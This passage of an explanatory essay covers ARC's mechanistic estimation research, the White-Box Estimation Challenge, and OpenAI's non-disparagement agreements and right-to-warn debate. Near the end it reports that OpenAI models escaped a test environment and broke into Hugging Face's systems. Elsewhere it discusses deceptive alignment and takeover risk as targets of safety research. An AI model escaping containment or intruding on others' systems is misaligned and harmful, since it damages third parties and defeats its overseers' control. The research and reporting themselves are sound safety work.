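Importance sampling performed best, followed by activation extrapolation, which beat both naive sampling and a simple Gaussian fit. Hilton acknowledged that the experiment only loosely compares methods that look inside a model with methods that don't, since the importance sampling used gradients and the extrapolation used only the last layer. He doesn't rely on importance sampling because it has to find inputs that trigger the event. In the worst case, this can be infeasible even for someone who can read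 the whole program, as cryptographic hash functions show.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted the more specific goal of outperforming random sampling at predicting a network's outputs. It previously had no benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough. Its new conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic estimate, deduced from a network's weights and structure, can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation.

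Let *M* be an architecture and θ its parameters. The network takes a random input *x* and a second input *c*, called the context. The principle says that each architecture has an estimator 𝔾, and each choice of θ has an explanation π no longer than a constant multiple of θ, such that for every tolerance ε the estimator runs in time

$$O\!\left(\frac{\text{Time}(M_\theta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

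and its error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

The first condition allows the estimator as much time as it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, up to a constant factor. The second requires its average squared error to be no larger than that of averaging the same number of random samples. With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator has to at least match the accuracy of averaging 10,000 samples.

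Random sampling meets both conditions, so the principle would be trivial without the further requirement that 𝔾 be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of this, but illustrates it with a network that takes *n*-bit inputs. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator checks a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no reason for the unchecked inputs to resemble the checked ones. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, which the estimator needs to give the right answer. ARC wants a mechanistic estimator because it expects one that uses structure to do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

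The context *c* prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer. ARC's first version of the principle had no context, so the explanation could just include the average output for 𝔾 to repeat. With a context drawn at random, 𝔾 has to answer a different question for each context, and a short explanation has no room for all the answers.

An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so a second version of the principle says that an algorithm can build π alongside training, in time proportional to the training. If that only doubled the cost of producing a model, ARC would consider it a small expense for avoiding catastrophe. In 2026 Michael Winer of ARC described the hoped-for process, which is to detect structure as training adds it, turn that structure into advice for the estimator, estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and train the model to reduce that estimate.

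The conjecture remains unproved, but ARC has confirmed special cases. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) gives mechanistic estimators that match sampling on problems such as estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. None of these problems has learned parameters, so none needs an explanation. Sampling's squared error after *N* samples is proportional to 1/*N*, so the sum of these errors over all *N* is infinite. ARC had also hoped that a stronger conjecture was true: some mechanistic estimator always makes the corresponding sum finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reports that this holds in several cases but fails in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample,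 which does not refute the original conjecture.

### Wide random networks

ARC's most developed result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a fixed function to each neuron, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) took MLPs with random weights and estimated each one's average output on Gaussian inputs without running it on any input.

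Their method passes an approximate probability distribution, described by its cumulants, through the network. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' means, the second-order ones are their variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a Gaussian distribution, for which they are all zero. The cumulants of the input are known exactly, since every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and everything else is 0.

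Multiplying by a weight matrix *W* changes the cumulants by a simple rule. A vector of means μ becomes *W*μ, and a covariance matrix Σ becomes *W*Σ*W*ᵀ. ReLU is harder because it is nonlinear. For instance, if a neuron's value is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, ReLU raises its mean to σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, and the result is no longer Gaussian. The method approximates ReLU with a series of polynomials to calculate the new cumulants up to some order *K*, and drops most of the rest. It repeats these two steps at each layer to estimate the mean output.

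ARC had proposed this general approach in 2022, but its accuracy turned out to depend on how it treats terms in which the same neuron appears twice. In a wide network, the covariance between two different neurons is typically small, but a neuron's variance is not. If those terms aren't corrected, cutting the series short leaves an error that stops falling as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues handle them separately, which makes the squared error fall in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ as the width *n* grows.

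One run of the network takes about *n*² operations per layer, so sampling takes time of order *n*²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². The best version of the new method takes time of order *n*/ε², a factor of *n* less. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial functions in place of ReLU, and a squared error no larger than order 1/*n*².

The experiments used ReLU networks. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth as many operations to reach the same error. To test rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a check for whether a neuron's value exceeded 3. With enough compute for 5,695 samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero when the probability is below about one in 5,700. The new method's relative error was under 30% for probabilities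 100 times lower than that. ARC wanted this kind of advantage, although a neuron crossing a threshold in a random network is a much simpler event than a model behaving deceptively.

Because the estimates are differentiable, a developer could also train a network on them, which ARC calls mechanistic training. Ordinary training may never sample a dangerous event, and so may do nothing to prevent it, but mechanistic training could lower the event's estimated probability before it happened. In a first demonstration, Wu and colleagues used mechanistic training to teach a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

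The advantage shrinks with depth, from a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers to between 10 and 100 with four. With eight layers, the highest-order version did worse than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the method is often slower than sampling in wall-clock time, because nobody has seriously optimised the code for real hardware.

The most important limit is that the networks are untrained. The method tracks the simplest departures from a Gaussian distribution, but training can make particular higher-order departures important. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, still to come, would be a way to update the estimator's advice after each step of training. One idea is to find a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC doesn't think this works as stated,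 because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse.

### How far trained networks are from an explanation

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. One family takes a sequence of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest. ARC explains such a network by estimating its accuracy mechanistically, and judges the estimate either by surprise accounting or by comparing its error with that of sampling. ARC usually considers the second test easier to pass.

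The smallest network ARC describes in this family has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input. Its output is linear on each of a few regions of the plane, so ARC could check them one at a time. With a handful of operations, ARC estimated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. A network with 32 parameters required shortcuts based on its approximate symmetries. ARC roughly matched sampling on that network and thinks it more or less understands it.

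The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest with one number left out. It used this idea to build a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy. But most of the remaining neurons in the trained network are densely connected, and ARC couldn't match them to parts of the handmade one, so knowing a good way to do the task did not explain why the trained network succeeds 95.3% of the time. ARC says that matching random sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough, and has posed it as an open challenge. The language models that can easily do the same task have billions of parameters.

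### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC turned the random-network problem into a public contest. It had offered prizes before, including one for matrix completion, but considered those problems more pedagogical or less central to its agenda. Entrants in the new contest receive the weights of random ReLU networks and estimate the average activations in the final layer. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, scores entries by their squared error and use of a computing budget, with lower scores better. Entrants may use any method, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

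In Phase 1, which used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey (jamesrahenry, 2026), shows that these differed greatly from plain random sampling. Leading entries ran the network on carefully spaced sets of inputs and skipped neurons that rarely or never fired. One team, Puffi, also analysed the first nine layers mathematically and used the result to correct its sampled answer, which cut the error by 17.6%. This hybrid scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, while the same team's purely mechanistic entry scored 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, about 18 times worse. Another team wrote in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that the analytic approach "was the wrong branch" and that the team had spent most of its effort on it.

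ARC's prediction was about the best possible algorithm, so a single round can't settle it. Another entrant in jamesrahenry's survey calculated that a method with the exact means and covariances at every layer would have scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, better than Puffi's hybrid. Nobody had a way to calculate them that accurately through 32 layers without using too much compute.

For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, to make methods like ARC's more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture a bound on these methods' error that depends on the ratio of depth to width, raised to the power *K*. The change cut that ratio from 1/8 to 1/64, which for *K* = 3 would reduce the bound by a factor of 512.

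By September, an entrant called 504aldo had described a mechanistic method based on ARC's in *Everything we tried*. The method ranked about tenth, and 504aldo measured the sampling methods from Phase 1 as about 200 times worse on the new networks. Claude wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction, and some of the code's constants were fitted to eight public networks. 504aldo didn't know how the higher-ranked entries worked. Submissions closed on 17 October, and the final ranking was to come from a fresh run on unseen networks.

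Sampling hybrids therefore won on deep, narrow networks, and a mechanistic method was far ahead of known sampling methods on wider, shallower ones. That fits ARC's theory, but the organisers had chosen the second shape to suit that theory. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, which cover a separate prize for the best algorithmic idea, also favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling. Real language models are deep as well as wide, so handling depth matters for the larger plan even before ARC considers the effects of training.

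### Matolcsi's obstacles and Christiano's odds

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, published a set of objections after leaving. He found the problem of facts that a network learns from the world the most daunting. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama", but nothing inside the network explains why a man of that name became famous, so an explanation of the network has to include this as a brute fact. But if the explanation can also include as a brute fact that a model behaves well whenever people ask it to, it will miss deceptive alignment. ARC had no rule for separating the two cases and hoped that a suitable measure of explanation quality would do so automatically.

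A defender of the approach answered that training already makes such choices. Gradient descent memorises Obama's name but compresses many facts about falling fruit into something like a law of gravity. If the search for explanations ran parallel to training, it would accept as brute facts only what the network had memorised, which would exclude deliberate deception because that is the product of reasoning. Matolcsi replied that training only needs to find whatever improves performance, whereas the search for explanations would have to account for scheming even where it made no difference to performance. He saw no way to do that without also wasting effort on countless irrelevant details.

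Hilton took the objections seriously. He also worried that small probability estimates might get lost in the noise and that anomaly detection might raise too many false alarms. But he thought the best case for ARC's research did not depend on the full plan. If ARC could develop a formal framework for heuristic explanations and apply it convincingly to neural networks, it would very likely be useful for something, just as a complete understanding of a network's mechanisms would be. Matolcsi countered that even this goal requires an answer to the problem of brute facts. After discussing it with others, Hilton agreed that no realistic alignment application could avoid the problem, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. He still expected the problem to become easier once ARC had a working notion of explanation, but now thought ARC should work on both to some extent in parallel.

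Winer points out that Matolcsi wrote before much of ARC's current agenda took shape. The matching sampling principle answers the complaint that ARC had no clear measure of progress. The problem of brute facts remains, however, and it appears in Christiano's definition of success. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, and using them to answer questions that sampling cannot answer. They also include handling models trained on real-world data, by separating what a model has learned about its environment from how its computation works.

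Christiano divides the gamble into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon itself. He considers this bet much riskier and gives it a less than even chance. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, which he considers an exceptional return for a project of its size. He also thinks the bet is now specific enough that, if ARC is going to fail, it has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

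## OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements and the right to warn

ARC's methods cannot yet show that a real language model is safe, so the public depends on AI companies and their staff for information about its dangers. In August 2022, while he still worked at OpenAI, Hilton published a post correcting what he saw as misconceptions about the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief technology officer reviewed a draft, though Hilton wrote that the views were his own. He estimated that around 100 of OpenAI's researchers worked on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. He thought its leaders cared about the risk of AI causing a catastrophe for humanity, and that its alignment work was much more than a token effort, but that the company should put more into it. He guessed that, if he had to choose, he would slow down OpenAI's capabilities work rather than speed it up, though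 he was very unsure.

One of the misconceptions was that OpenAI was purely a for-profit company. Hilton pointed out that a nonprofit board had the highest authority, and that investors signed papers putting OpenAI's mission ahead of any obligation to make money. One reader thought the post would make OpenAI look safer than it was, even if Hilton didn't intend that. Another objected to his view that disagreements over OpenAI's strategy were largely empirical, because the worst alignment failures may produce no evidence until it is too late. Hilton replied that he had meant the disagreements were about predictions rather than values, and that OpenAI's leaders had considered such arguments and reached different conclusions.

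### What departing staff signed

Hilton left OpenAI in 2023. To keep his vested equity, the stake in the company he had already earned, he signed a non-disparagement agreement, promising not to criticise OpenAI.

OpenAI's exit papers from the following year (2024) show how this worked. In a covering letter, OpenAI told departing staff with vested units (its form of equity) that they had 60 days to sign a release "in order to retain such Units". The only specific benefit the release lists for the employee is keeping those units.

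In return, the employee promised to keep the terms confidential "now and forever", except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family. The employee also promised, with no end date, not to make disparaging statements to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". An employee who broke either promise would be liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", and OpenAI could recover the equity and its legal costs. The contract still let employees give information to government agencies and take part in their investigations, so it mainly restricted what employees could tell the public.

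### The disclosure and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the agreement. In a statement reproduced in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, he said that he and his wife had decided his freedom to speak mattered more than the equity he expected to lose. In a Vox article of 17 May, quoted on Willison's blog, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that former staff could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed, and that anyone who refused to sign it or broke its terms could lose equity probably worth millions of dollars.

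Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the provision, but said he "did not know this was happening". Within days, Gizmodo relayed a second Vox report, based on leaked documents, that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers giving the company the power to take back vested equity. Their signatures do not prove that they read every clause, but these clauses were unusual and concerned a large part of people's pay. Jason Kwon, then general counsel, had signed the exit letter.

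Vox also quoted another threat, in which OpenAI told one departing employee that people who didn't sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events", in which a private company lets its staff sell shares to investors. Without these sales, an employee could keep the equity but have no practical way to sell it.

On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed the agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Kwon apologised for the distress.

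Hilton made his own position public in the same month. The Decoder's *OpenAI's oppressive gag orders silenced ex-employees until now, two more speak out* quotes him as saying he signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". He had left on good terms and had no plans to criticise OpenAI, but he was disappointed that a company promising to develop AI for the benefit of humanity would use such a contract. He argued that major AI developers must protect people who want to speak out in the public interest. By then, OpenAI had contacted him about lifting the restrictions.

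The threat over share sales remained. CNBC, which Zvi quotes, reported that in at least two sales former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, compared with $10 million for current employees. OpenAI also reserved the right to buy back a former employee's stake at "fair market value". Staff had declared this value as zero to the tax authorities when they received their units, and some feared the company could take their stakes for nothing. OpenAI said it had never required a sale at zero.

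In June 2024 OpenAI changed its policy so that current and former staff could take part equally in share sales. CNBC (2024) reported that current staff still go first if people want to sell more shares than investors have agreed to buy. Fortune (2024) noted that earlier rules had also penalised former employees who joined competitors. The change removed much of the remaining financial pressure, but because it was a matter of policy, OpenAI could in principle reverse it.

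### The dispute over canaries

Soon after OpenAI's announcement, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, listed former employees who might still be under the agreement. More than 500 people might have signed it, and only five had publicly reported being released. Several people on the list held senior jobs in AI policy or safety testing, including Hilton's collaborator Paul Christiano, then at the US AI Safety Institute. The post invited anyone free of the agreement to say so, which would make the others' silence more conspicuous. The idea came from warrant canaries, in which a company states that it has never received a secret demand for data and removes the statement if it receives one.

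Hilton objected to part of the reasoning. He wrote that people who lead safety testing or policy work usually avoid attacking AI companies anyway, because they don't want to look partisan, and that he would be surprised if the agreement had constrained them much in their official duties. Another commenter replied that such a person might still feel compelled to speak, and that an undisclosed personal incentive to stay quiet would then matter a great deal. Hilton accepted this and said his first comment had come across too strongly.

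Hilton called it "highly inappropriate" for OpenAI to have issued these agreements so widely, with such aggressive tactics and a ban on disclosing them, given the technology it was developing. He thought the agreements did more damage when the people who signed them were more prominent and credible. But he thought the post was wrong to treat disparagement as part of most of these people's jobs. He added that enforcing an agreement would have looked extremely bad for OpenAI, so the agreements' main effect depended on how constrained people felt, which outsiders could not easily see. Some people might not have noticed the clause. Hilton disclosed that he had a financial interest in OpenAI and had been under an agreement until recently.

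Hilton also disagreed with the post about what the contract prohibited. According to the post, the contract banned any action that might harm OpenAI's finances, because it included a promise not to "interfere with OpenAI's relationship" with employees, investors, suppliers and others. Hilton thought this clause was only meant to stop people from stealing business relationships. The reply was that "interference" in contracts typically covers anything that disrupts or damages a business, and that the wording seemed broad enough to include the company's valuation. A note later added to the post included Hilton's objection and an admission that he might be right.

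The text of the release somewhat supports Hilton's reading. The clause protects relationships with particular groups, and the section on damages refers to "non-solicitation" without mentioning interference separately, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of poaching. Still, a former employee who told an investor that OpenAI was unsafe would have had reason to worry under either reading.

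Hilton and his critics also disagreed over how many people OpenAI had actually released. Hilton thought the question was mostly moot because the company had withdrawn the contract, and said he believed he was in the same category as most former employees. His critics replied that people still under the agreement could not say so, and that those who had taken policy jobs without disclosing the agreement had already damaged public trust.

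Piper joined the discussion with better evidence. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the releases, and all of them, along with many others, later told her they were no longer bound. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email. People who had signed earlier did not always receive it, but could get released by writing to the company. Her sources were not a random sample, but she had no reason to think OpenAI could have singled them out for special treatment.

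Jeremy Schlatter, a former employee, gave one reason for the public silence in a comment that Zvi reproduces. He said that OpenAI had released him from the ban on criticism but apparently not from the ban on mentioning the agreement, so he asked for permission before saying anything. Hilton suggested other reasons, including reluctance to join a controversy and some remaining legal ambiguity. Beth Barnes, head of research at the AI evaluator METR, said the ambiguity arose partly because OpenAI had released her by email, while the contract required both parties to sign any change.

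Barnes also thought the non-disparagement clause had not been the biggest obstacle to criticism. Separate confidentiality agreements already prevented people from using what they had seen inside a company. Companies could also punish critics informally, such as by becoming less willing to collaborate with them. On this view, withdrawing the exit agreement would still leave people unable to voice the most useful criticism.

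### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024 Hilton and twelve others addressed that problem in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven signed by name: Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, past or present employees of Google DeepMind. Of the six who stayed anonymous, four were current OpenAI employees. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many risks from AI are not yet regulated.

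They asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism, in which people could raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.
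4. They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In a statement that Zvi quotes, Hilton said he signed because AI companies reassure the public mainly through voluntary commitments, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies keep them. His example was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. He called it "well-drafted and thorough", but worried that commercial pressure might leave the teams carrying it out with too little time. An employee who discovered a broken commitment could turn only to the company itself. OpenAI's contracts for new staff had once put their vested equity at risk if the company fired them for breaching confidentiality. Hilton gave OpenAI credit for retracting that clause, but noted that it could still fire or sue employees.

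Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought the fourth request was a serious mistake. He supported some form of whistleblower protection, but said that disclosing a leading developer's confidential information could be dangerous, and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will". He argued that employees had long been free to discuss the dangers of AI in public because companies trusted them with secrets, and that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if that trust broke down. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues invited her into discussions of product launches, knowing that she might delay one, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

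The letter partly addresses Achiam's objection. Its signatories accept that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They also accept that people should use an adequate anonymous process first once one exists, and should be free to go public only until then. A company could therefore largely protect its secrets by building a good process, which gives it a reason to build one. But the letter doesn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate, so in practice the employee might. The exception for trade secrets also appears only in the third request. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, separates trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential matters, such as internal discussions. Writing that distinction into the fourth request would have met much of Achiam's objection.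 Zvi supported the first three requests but thought the fourth went too far as written, although he considered protection from lawsuits reasonable.

The signatories made few specific allegations, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out. Kokotajlo's one concrete complaint in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. The case for the letter does not depend on a hidden scandal, and Nanda said he signed without having anything to warn about. Saunders (2024) attached the letter to his testimony before the US Senate in September 2024.

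### From exit papers to OpenAI's structure

Hilton next spoke publicly about nonprofit control of OpenAI, which he had cited in the company's favour in 2022. OpenAI planned to hand control of its business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. On 11 April 2025, Hilton and eleven other former employees asked the court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to accept an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. According to Fortune, they accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots and the mission that had attracted them. The case went to trial in 2026.

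Later in April 2025 Hilton also signed an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by former employees, legal scholars and others. The signatories argued that the existing structure gave the two officials the power to enforce OpenAI's duty to the public. Under the new structure, they argued, only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and they would have a strong incentive to favour profit. OpenAI argued that it needed a more conventional structure to attract investment and staff. The signatories replied that this could justify the change only if humanity were better off with OpenAI ahead of its competitors, and they cited its treatment of departing employees as one reason to doubt that.

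The restructuring went ahead in October 2025, but with 20 concessions to the attorneys general. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, and a committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026) called the result a major loss for the public but said it preserved this critical responsibility. Five staff members of two advocacy groups signed the update, but Hilton did not.

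The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that it had used its power twice, formally requesting delays to models. Other evidence is less reassuring. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test, but advised that stopping it "was not required". Hugging Face told the public about the attack before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Not For Private Gain does not report that anyone at OpenAI tried to raise the alarm and was silenced, so the incident is not evidence of retaliation, but it does support Hilton's more basic point that employees may see warning signs long before the public does.

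His worry about the Preparedness Framework also looks justified. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year, but by September 2026 it was 17 months old. By then the company had judged that a forthcoming model, Astra, had critical capabilities in cyber operations, and the framework still had no safeguards for that level. OpenAI did pause some of Astra's training and testing, and in August it announced it would update the framework.

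### The four requests in 2026

OpenAI has largely met the letter's first request. It has withdrawn its standard non-disparagement agreement, promised not to take away vested equity and opened its share sales to former staff, although mutual non-disparagement agreements may remain in force. Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, without tying them to vested equity, and began removing them in June 2024.

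Legislation has partly met the second request. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. The law is narrower than the letter's proposal, which also covered former staff and included an independent expert organisation.

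The third request, for a culture of open criticism, is harder to verify, and none of the concessions that Not For Private Gain describes deals with employees who speak out. Neither those concessions nor SB 53 meets the fourth request. SB 53 now protects an employee who takes confidential evidence of a danger to the California attorney general, but not one who takes it to a newspaper.
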